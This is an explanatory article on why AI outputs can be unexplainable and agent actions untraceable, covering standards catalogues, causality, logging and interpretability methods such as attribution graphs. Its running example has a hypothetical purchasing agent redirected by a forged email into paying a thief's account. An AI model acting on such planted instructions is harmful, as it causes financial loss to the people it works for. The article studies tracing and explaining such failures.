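# Unexplainable and untraceable AI outputs and actions

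## What is the difference between an unexplainable output and an untraceable action?

Unexplainable outputs and untraceable actions are two ways people can fail to establish why an artificial intelligence (AI) system did something. An output is what a model returns for an input, such as a text, a score or a classification. It is unexplainable when nobody can give a reason for it that a person can understand and test. An action is a change an AI system makes to something outside itself, such as a payment or a file edit. It is untraceable when nobody can connect it to the inputs, system, decisions or people behind it. The two failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, although they often occur together and catalogues of AI risks tend to list them under one heading.

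### Two catalogue entries

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, describes both problems together in the explainability entry of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The entry is mostly about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. TC260 attributes "unpredictable and untraceable outputs" to a "black-box or grey-box" process, whose inner workings people can see only in part or not at all. As a result, according to TC260, people struggle to correct an anomaly quickly or to trace its origin and hold someone accountable.

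That sentence contains at least three separate complaints. An output is unpredictable if nobody knows what it will be before it appears, and this can be true of an output that is easy to explain and trace. Nobody can predict a lottery draw, for example, but the organisers know exactly which machine produced the numbers and how. A model that rejects every application from one postcode is predictable, yet its developers may have no idea why it does so. Untraceability can also have causes outside the model. If a company deletes its records after a week, nobody can recover the origin of an output from last month, however transparent the model was. TC260 blames the inference process for all of these problems, so the technical remedy it proposes is to explain a system's internal structure, reasoning logic, interfaces and results more clearly, which would not identify the employee who switched the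 system on.

Elsewhere in the same framework, TC260 does call for a traceability system, with digital certificates for AI services open to the public and labels on their outputs. This is a different sense of tracing, since a label shows readers that a machine made a picture but doesn't help a developer find out why the picture came out wrong.

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that it is not binding, but they think it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. Published accounts of the changes mention no new wording for the explainability entry. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists finer risk classes, five grades of risk and guidelines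 for each stage of a system's life. Sheehan and Singer focus on open-source models, employment and catastrophic risks. These summaries would probably have included a new definition, though they could have left out a small edit.

Version 2.0 of the framework does give record-keeping more attention. It lists explainability among its technical measures and, separately, logging among its guidelines for systems in operation, according to *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs. Of the kinds of tracing, commentators in China still mainly single out labelling. Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing sees the new version as emphasising labels and traceability for AI-generated content.

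Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, describe IBM's atlas of the same name as a taxonomy drawn from earlier research, real cases and experts, meant partly to give firms a shared vocabulary. One of its entries, IBM's *Unexplainable and untraceable actions risk for AI* (2025), warns that explanations, "lineage and trace information" and source attribution for the actions of AI agents "might be difficult, imprecise or unobtainable". The entry therefore treats missing reasons, histories and source credits as a single risk. It also warns that wrong explanations might lead to over-trust. This danger is particular to explanations, because a plausible but mistaken reason can easily give people false confidence, whereas a gap in the records does not.

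For outputs, the overview page of IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025), which is about three months older than the entry on actions, lists "Untraceable attribution" and "Unexplainable output" as separate risks. Other recent catalogues also separate the two problems for agents. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They place traceable identity and auditability under design and development, and legibility under operation and monitoring. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, gives "Inability to audit failures due to missing decision traces" its own number in its risk register.

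### How an output becomes an action

A large language model is a neural network, which is a very long series of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, that turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets them by adjusting each one slightly, over and over, so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. A large model has billions of weights, and in general no single weight corresponds to a rule that a programmer had in mind.

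Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

An operator or developer chooses the temperature, *T*. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher than the other. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent at 0.5. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next position. The same model can therefore return different outputs for the same input, and each output depends partly on chance.

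An agent is a model run in a loop that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Suppose a company has a purchasing agent that pays suppliers' invoices as they fall due. A program gives the model an invoice. The model returns a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for another program to do something. In this case, the request is to look up the supplier in the company's database. The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The model then returns a tool call with an amount and an account number, and the bank moves the money.

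The model itself produced only tokens. The payment went through because somebody had connected those tokens to a bank account and given the program a credential, a digital key that the bank accepts. An action therefore has all the difficulties of the output that triggered it, plus others involving keys, permissions and the software in between. Bengio and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier generative models by this ability to act directly on their surroundings and connected systems.

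Suppose the agent pays a genuine €40,000 invoice into an account that does not belong to the supplier. What the company can find out depends heavily on its logs, the time-stamped records that software writes as it runs. A log may hold the full text the model received, each tool call and its result, the model version and the credential in use, or it may hold only a line recording that a payment went out. Developers decide how much to log, usually before anyone knows what questions will come up. Even a detailed log is only evidence from which an investigator recovers the trace, the chain from the payment back to the inputs, system, decisions and people that led to it.

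### What counts as a cause

Explaining and tracing both involve a search for causes, so both depend on what counts as a cause. On an influential account, from Judea Pearl's *Causality* (2000) and James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), a factor is a cause of a result, roughly, if changing the factor would have changed the result. The change must be what Pearl and Woodward call an intervention, which alters the factor directly and affects the result only through that factor. Suppose *X* had the value *x* and the result *Y* had the value *y*. Then *X* = *x* was a cause of *Y* = *y* if setting *X* to some other value *x*′ would have made *Y* differ from *y*. A statement like this, about what would have happened had one factor been different, is called a counterfactual.

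Establishing what caused an action requires more than a sequence of events. Suppose the log shows that an email with new bank details reached the agent at 9:02 and that the payment left at 9:03. The order suggests that the email affected the payment, but the agent may have ignored it. To find out, an investigator has to rerun the task without the email, keep everything else the same and see where the money goes. Because the model's outputs are sampled, one rerun proves little. If the payment went to the wrong account in 90 of 100 runs with the email and in 1 of 100 without it, the investigator could say that the email greatly raised the probability of the error. For a system with a random step, that is often the strongest causal claim possible.

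The test counts far too many things as causes, including the bank's existence, since the payment could not have gone astray without it. Investigators use their own judgment, not the logs, to pick out the few causes that someone could have controlled or that departed from normal practice. The test can also miss causes. If the email and a corrupted entry in the supplier database both contained the same wrong account number, removing only one would still leave the money going to the wrong place, so the test would absurdly count neither as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Pearl addressed this in 2005 by letting the test hold other factors at chosen values. With the database entry held at the correct number, removing the email changes the result, so the email counts as a cause.

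### Four things a trace can lead back to

A manager who demands a trace of the €40,000 might want any of four things. One is the computation by which the model got from its input text to that account number rather than another. Another is the training data that gave the model the tendency it showed here. The manager may instead want to know which agent acted, in which run, and at which step the wrong number entered, or which person or organisation gave the agent authority to spend the money.

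Different people hold the evidence for each. Studying the computation requires access to the weights, which the company that sells the model may not grant. That company usually also holds the training data. To identify the agent and the step, the purchasing company needs its own logs and a separate identity for each agent. When one agent passes work to another, there are more points where the record can have gaps. The evidence about authority is in contracts, job descriptions and access settings. An investigator can fully answer one of these questions and make no progress on the others.

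Existing software standards mostly treat traceability as a link between recorded items, or between actions and those responsible for them. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) collects several definitions. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. The US standards agency NIST asks that people be able to trace security-relevant actions to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". In the invoice case, that entity would be the company or the manager who delegated the task, not the model.

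Even identifying which system acted can be hard. An agent's behaviour depends on the model version, the instructions, the tools and various settings, and any of these can change while the agent's name stays the same. Azarang describes a software pipeline in which the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records of one build, and the one remaining identifier was the same for two different releases. The same preprint surveys the documentation of 47 delivery platforms and finds none whose default record includes a fingerprint of the full configuration, computed from its contents so that any change would show. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, 16 give the configuration a version number by default, but people select versions through labels that they can later reassign to a different version. The survey covers only what vendors document, and a platform may record more.

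Azarang also separates traceability from justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time was good enough reason to take the step. Azarang discusses software releases, but the distinction applies here too. The purchasing company might trace every step of the payment back to its finance manager and still have to ask whether the manager's permission covered payments to a newly changed account.

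*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) gives a more demanding definition, drawing on AI principles and policy documents from around the world. It defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people built it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. An investigator using this definition would also want to know who decided that the purchasing agent could pay without a phone call to the supplier, what they hoped to save, and which tests they ran before giving it the credential. These are good questions, and a log of the run would not contain the answers. But the definition makes explanation part of traceability, so an unexplained action could never count as fully traced.

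A narrower usage of "traceability" is more convenient for comparison. It is also closer to ordinary use outside AI. Thylstrup, Archer and Ravn (2022) note in *Traceability* that the topic has become prominent in fields including health, finance and supply chain management. For example, a food company can trace a bad batch of lettuce to one packing plant and recall it before anyone knows how the bacteria got in.

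### One payment, four cases

In the table, "traced" means the company has recovered the chain from the payment back to the inputs, the agent's run and the person who authorised it. "Explained" means somebody can say why the money went to that account and has tested that reason.

| | Explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|
| **Traced** | The log identifies the run and the manager behind it. Tests show that a forged email redirected the payment. | The log identifies the run and the manager behind it. The agent had the right account number and used another, and nobody knows why. |
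| **Not traced** | Tests show that a forged email redirected the payment. Several agents share one credential, and nobody knows which of them paid or at whose request. | The company has a line on its bank statement and nothing else. |

If the payment is both traced and explained, the log contains all the text the agent received, including the invoices and an email, apparently from the supplier, that announces new bank details. Staff rerun the task many times both with and without the email. The money nearly always goes to the thief's account when the email is included and to the supplier's when it is left out. Staff also know that the finance manager started the run that morning, under a rule that allowed payments of up to €50,000. This explanation is quite shallow, because it doesn't cover why the model treated the email as genuine, but it is probably enough for a company that wants to prevent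 another theft.

In a second version of this case, there is no email and the log is intact. The log shows that the database returned the correct account number, but the agent's next tool call contains the number of another supplier, which it had looked up earlier that day. Staff repeat the run two hundred times from the same inputs, and the payment is correct each time. They know which agent acted, at which step, with what information and on whose authority, so the trace is about as good as a company could hope for. Saying that the agent mixed up two suppliers only restates the error. To explain why the wrong number had any real chance of coming out, staff would have to look inside the network, and even a full record of its arithmetic may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a reason.

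An action can also be explainable but untraceable, which is easier to overlook. Four purchasing agents share one credential, and the company keeps no log of their runs. The forged email is still in the shared mailbox, and the thief's account number appears nowhere else in the company's files. A copy of the agent pays the thief when the email is present and the supplier when it is absent. This explains the payment reasonably well, whichever of the four agents made it. The company can block such emails in future, but it cannot establish which agent paid, which employee had set it to work, or whether that employee had any authority over €40,000.

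In the last case, the mailbox is also empty, the logs are gone, and the seller has withdrawn that version of the model. The bank can confirm the amount, the time and the receiving account. Fraud, a software fault or a dishonest employee would explain these facts equally well. Because nobody can be identified, the loss starts to look like what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems to deserve blame.

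Real cases will often not fit neatly into one cell, because tracing and explanation can each be partial. An action may be traced to the right department but not to a particular person, and an explanation may cover why an account was chosen but not the timing.

### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), using a spam filter and a small network for reading handwritten digits as examples. First, companies and states keep systems secret on purpose. Second, most people lack the expertise to read code. Third, machine learning, at the scale at which it becomes useful, works with so many variables at once, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow how an input led to a result.

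All three could apply in the invoice case. The seller treats the model's weights and training data as trade secrets. The finance manager receives the complete log but cannot read it. The engineers can read the log and have the weights, but they still cannot explain why the model chose the other supplier's number.

Scale is the only source of opacity specific to machine learning. Banks kept their lending rules secret long before they had neural networks, and a layman understands little of a tax code or a hospital chart. Secrecy has familiar remedies in disclosure and outside audits, as does lack of expertise in training and competent advisers. None of these requires a discovery about neural networks, so when a company calls its model a black box but is merely declining to open its files, the opacity comes from company policy.

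Burrell's list covers systems that somebody could at least try to inspect. It doesn't cover missing logs or a credential shared by four agents, because she was writing about classifiers, not agents with access to a bank account. Missing logs and shared credentials are ordinary failures of record-keeping, and a company can have them even with a payment program simple enough for any of its engineers to understand.

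## Why is a fully recorded computation not an explanation?

A company that runs a language model on its own machines could save the weights, the input, the random draws that picked each token, and the activations (the numbers that the network's units produce along the way). These files determine the output completely, and an engineer could redo any of the multiplications by hand. The files for the misdirected €40,000 would contain every step by which the wrong account number got its score, but the engineer still couldn't tell the finance manager why the error happened or when it might happen again.

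A fully recorded computation is hard to understand partly because it has so many steps. Networks also spread each concept over many neurons and often do the same job in several places, so even an engineer with time to examine every step would struggle to say what any one number was for.

### Too many steps, and none with a name

A model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per weight for each token it produces, though some designs use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. A model that uses all of its 70 billion weights therefore does about 140 billion operations per token. Someone who checked one operation a second would need more than 4,400 years to check a single token, and an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

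A long computation can still have a short explanation. A payroll program does a great deal of arithmetic, but its programmers gave the intermediate quantities names such as "gross pay" and "tax", so an auditor can quickly find the line that miscalculated the tax. The quantities inside a neural network have no names, and nothing in training favours a layout that people can read. To explain an output, someone first has to find out which groups of numbers work as a unit and what each unit represents.

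### More features than neurons

The obvious unit to study is the neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Some neurons have a clear role, such as those in image models that respond to curves. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and a common explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, uses this word for a network's ability to represent more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property the network tracks, such as a colour or the language of a text. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across several neurons, called a direction, and these directions overlap.

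Three colours and two neurons are enough to show this, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses them as its illustration. One way to fit the colours in is to point them in three directions, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the first neuron's activity, and the second number is the second neuron's. To calculate how much red is present, the network multiplies each activity by the matching number in red's pair and adds the results. A purely red input produces the activities (1, 0), so the reading for red is 1 and the readings for green and blue are both −0.5. If the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, the readings become 1 for red and 0 for green and blue, which is exactly right.

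A person who looks at one neuron learns much less. When the first neuron is at −0.5, the input could be green or blue. The readings also become inaccurate when colours occur together. Red and green at full strength give a reading of only 0.5 each, while all three colours at once give the activities (0, 0), the same as no colour at all. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. Language probably suits it well, since most sentences have nothing to do with Dallas, tax or the colour green. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so its features interfere far less than the three colours do.

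*Toy Models of Superposition* studied very small networks and warned that it was unclear which findings would carry over to real ones. Researchers have since extracted millions of readable features from language models, which is consistent with superposition. But according to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), the number of features that models actually use remains poorly understood.

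### Removing a part and finding it replaced

Researchers can study what a part of a model does by removing it and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers, which move information from one token to another, while a language model was recalling facts. Another layer would often compensate, so the ablation affected the answer less than the removed layer's contribution had suggested. This compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses.

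An ablation can therefore make an important part look unimportant. The saved activations from the original run don't help much, because the second layer changed its behaviour only after the researchers removed the first.

Duplication causes a similar problem without any repair. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes duplication from repair. It cites earlier work on models that reason in writing, where several pathways produce the same answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. If one pathway fails, the others are already producing the answer.

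### Two switches and one lamp

The simplest case of duplication is an OR gate, which has two inputs and outputs 1 if at least one of them is on. When both are on, removing only one leaves the output at 1, so an engineer who scores each input by the effect of its removal gives both a score of 0. But removing both changes the output to 0. The forged email and the corrupted database entry in the invoice example had the same structure.

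Another method starts with both inputs off and adds one. Adding A raises the output from 0 to 1, so A scores 1, and B scores 1 by the same reasoning. Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, average over every order in which the inputs could be added. If A comes first, A makes the whole difference, and if A comes second, it makes none. With *f* for the gate's output:

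φ_A = ½ [*f*(A) − *f*(nothing)] + ½ [*f*(A and B) − *f*(B)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

B also gets one half. The table compares this with an AND gate, which gives the output 1 only if both inputs are on.

| Method | OR gate: score of A, score of B | AND gate: score of A, score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start with both on and remove one | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Start with both off and add one | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
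| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Removal measures whether an input was necessary given the other, addition measures whether it was enough alone, and the Shapley value divides the credit between the inputs. Reading one kind of score as another can lead to wrong predictions. An engineer who sees that A has a Shapley value of one half might block A and expect the output to weaken. Blocking A would change nothing in the OR gate but would switch the output off in the AND gate, even though the Shapley values are the same in both.

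In real networks, "removing" a part can also mean several things. Researchers can set its activation to zero or replace it with the activation from another input, a method called resampling. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared both methods on the same neurons and found that their results disagreed completely.

### When explanation methods disagree

Banks and hospitals were using feature attribution methods long before researchers could study the inside of large language models. These methods score each part of a model's input, such as an applicant's income or age, by how much it contributed to the output. "Feature" here means an item of input, not a direction inside the network. Two methods can differ in which items score highest, in how they rank the same items, or in whether they give an item a positive or negative score.

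Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84 per cent said they had met disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. The study found that they had no principled way to decide which method to believe, and it called for measures to distinguish reliable explanations from unreliable ones. The interviews show that disagreement is common among the people asked, but they don't measure how often a given method is wrong. Two methods might disagree and both be correct because they answer different questions, as removal and addition do in the OR gate. That would still be a problem for a bank that has to give a rejected applicant one main reason.

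One response is to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. The bank would then get fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two methods can miss the same thing.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a more basic limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for a baseline, such as an average applicant. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients, two popular methods, meet both conditions.

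Suppose a lending model uses only income. It gives the applicant 60 points and the baseline 50, so any complete method must give income a score of 10. The score is 10 whether a small rise in the applicant's income would raise or lower the result, because curves of both kinds can pass through the same two points. With several inputs, the proof also requires the method to be linear and the class of models to be flexible enough to contain the necessary curves, as neural networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour close to the applicant, there is a model with both. A test that uses only the score therefore can do no better than random guessing at telling apart two models that have the same score but behave differently near the applicant.

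The theorem is about what can happen among all possible models. Trained models might rarely be such difficult cases, and the scores can be quite informative for a model known to be simple. Staff can still test the lending model directly by raising the income by €1,000 and running it again. For many purposes, the result is what the applicant wanted to know.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a newer theorem about ranking a model's inputs by importance. When two inputs rise and fall together, such as income and the value of a person's house, two equally accurate models trained in the same way may rely on different ones. If a ranking puts one of these inputs above the other and stays the same for both models, it must be wrong about at least one model. The only ways to avoid this are to change the ranking between models or leave the two inputs unordered. The authors also had the four-line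 proof checked by computer. The result matters most to a company that retrains its model every month and finds that the main reason for rejecting people has changed although the decisions have not.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Methods that score the input treat the network as a black box. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a network by intervening on its internal activations, and a basic technique for this is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, and gives Sacramento when the city is Oakland. A researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then runs the Oakland prompt again, replaces one activation with its value from the Dallas run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the answer moves towards Austin, the patched location carried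 information that distinguishes the two cities.

To measure the effect, the researcher can take *d*, the score of Austin minus the score of Sacramento:

share recovered = (*d*_patched − *d*_Oakland) / (*d*_Dallas − *d*_Oakland)

If *d* is 4 for Dallas, −4 for Oakland and 2 after the patch, patching that location recovers 6/8, or 75 per cent, of the difference. Repeating the patch at every layer and token gives a map of where the relevant information was. Each patch is an intervention in Pearl and Woodward's sense, so the map shows causes and not just correlations.

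The direction of copying matters, for the same reason as in the OR gate. Patching Dallas activations into the Oakland run is an addition and can reveal each of two duplicate parts, while patching Oakland activations into the Dallas run is a removal and may miss both. The map also shows only locations, not what information was there ("Texas") or what the network did with it next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this limitation as the reason for studying circuits, the connected sets of parts that together produce a behaviour, and not just individual features.

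### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the connections between a model's internal features on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and the links between them.

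Each layer of such a language model has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a block of neurons, processes the information at each token. Both read from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results to it. Because the MLP neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute that approximates their outputs using a large set of artificial units. The training penalises having many units active at once, which tends to separate the overlapping features. For Haiku, the largest substitute had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

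The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place, and it is a rough copy. For a test model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the match would presumably be better on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. However, the substitute for Haiku had a normalised error of about 22 per cent in reproducing the MLPs, against 11.5 per cent for the test model's substitute.

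To study one prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections to the substitute. First, they run the original model, copy its attention patterns (the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one), and hold these fixed, along with certain scaling factors. Second, they add error nodes, which supply the difference between the substitute's values and the original's at each point. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt. This match is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error nodes would make up the difference however bad the substitute was.

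Freezing has a large practical benefit, which is that the direct influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

*A*(s→t) = *a*(s) × *w*(s→t)

Here *a*(s) is the activation of the source feature and *w*(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2. If the other contributions add up to 1, the target receives 3, two thirds of it from "Texas". Each contribution is an arrow in the graph, which has the words of the prompt at one end and the possible next tokens at the other.

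Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps those with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

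The finished diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in that model and check whether the other features and the output change as the arrows imply.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" group reduced the activity of "Texas", and the model gave other state capitals. When the features that promote capitals were suppressed, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

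In the most persuasive test, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt. Haiku then answered Sacramento, although the prompt still said Dallas. There is no obvious reason this would have worked if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". But the graph also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so Haiku apparently used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

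This explains an output in a way that nobody could have from the raw activations, and it predicts the effects of changes that the researchers hadn't yet made. But the explanation is partial, because it shows that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, but not how the model recognised that Dallas is in Texas.

The results for addition are less tidy. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph contains one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. If so, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but it gave 91. They advise against reading too much into the 98.

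### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are a biased sample of successes, and that even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing. The estimate is informal, and the method's inventors based it on mostly short prompts. The success rate would probably be lower for a company trying to explain a puzzling output from a long agent run.

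Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature, which is good but far from perfect. One layer after a change, the replacement model responded much like the original, but the difference between them grew large over many layers.

Some failures follow directly from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with a choice of 1776, 1945 and 1865. The model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the text after "(b)", which is true but useless, because it doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. That happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

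The purchasing agent that used another supplier's account number may well be such a case. A graph would probably trace the number back to the earlier lookup and stop there. But the company wants to know why the model used that lookup instead of the correct one, and the answer would largely be in the attention patterns.

Other graphs fail because error nodes take up most of the diagram. This happened when Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malicious software. The researchers couldn't trace the origin of the refusal because hardly any readable features were active on the scrambled words. Graphs can also leave out the cause of an output. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about an unfamiliar person, the cause may be that these features were inactive, but an ordinary graph wouldn't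 show this because it contains only active features.

Anthropic later released an open version of the tools, so outside researchers can now make graphs for models with public weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to Gemma 3, a Google model that takes images as well as text. Human experts still have to derive the final circuit from the graph, so the method remains far too slow to explain outputs routinely.

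### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour and passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

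Méloux and colleagues found 85 different parts of this network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then tried to assign a logical role, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in these circuits. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 assignments that were consistent with its activations. They also worked in reverse, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for places in the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. A network can compute XOR, for instance, as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both of the algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 placements in the network. By the field's usual standards, each of these accounts is a valid explanation, but most of them contradict one another.

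The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same neurons.

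Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the main replies to their argument. The first is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a model, whether or not other explanations exist. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The second is that the tests are too lax, and a stricter standard would also require researchers to justify everything a circuit leaves out. The third is that tiny networks may be a poor guide to large ones. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is possible but think that anyone who relies on it should show why the problem would disappear in larger networks.

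Evidence from larger models suggests that the same behaviour can still have more than one valid circuit, at least in some cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* measured how often alternative circuits occur in real models and found them common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If this holds up, it is a problem for investigators, who often want to explain outputs that could easily have been different.

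Circuits also depend on how researchers look for them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others of the same meaning can yield a substantially different one, and it proposes a method with stability guarantees. The size of the components matters too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLPs, are much the same across examples of a task but overlap heavily between tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. Neither kind is both consistent across examples and specific to the task, as one would want the mechanism behind a behaviour to be.

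Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Different circuits might describe the same mechanism but leave out different parts of it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that reached this conclusion, but reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable in function. When it varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis, the evidence did not hold up. That would be a problem for a company that had filed one of the resulting circuits with a regulator.

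The practical reply seems right for repairs. If suppressing a group of features reliably stops an error, it doesn't matter much that another diagram would also have fitted. The reply is less convincing when somebody claims to have found the reason for a past output, because then a rival account that fits equally well is a serious objection. Researchers can reduce the risk of giving the wrong reason by claiming only what the rival circuits have in common. If every circuit that survives testing passes through "Texas", they can be fairly confident about that step without making claims about the others.

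### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a cheaper way to look inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number at the end of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each number at an earlier point. Gurnee and colleagues compute it between the residual stream at a given layer and at the last one, and average it over a thousand prompts:

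*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Here *h*_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. Multiplying an activation by this table, and then by the weights the model uses to score its vocabulary, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later, in a typical context. Once the table exists, reading a layer takes little more than one multiplication, whereas an attribution graph requires a trained substitute and a lot of expert work.

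For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment with 50 prompts that require an unspoken middle step. The swap produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This test is more systematic than the Dallas example and also reports the failures.

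Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the directions that the lens can read. Typically about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. They seem to influence the model's answers far more than that share would suggest. In a separate test with 90 prompts, the researchers split their representation of the middle step into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they also prevented the remainder from affecting the J-space.

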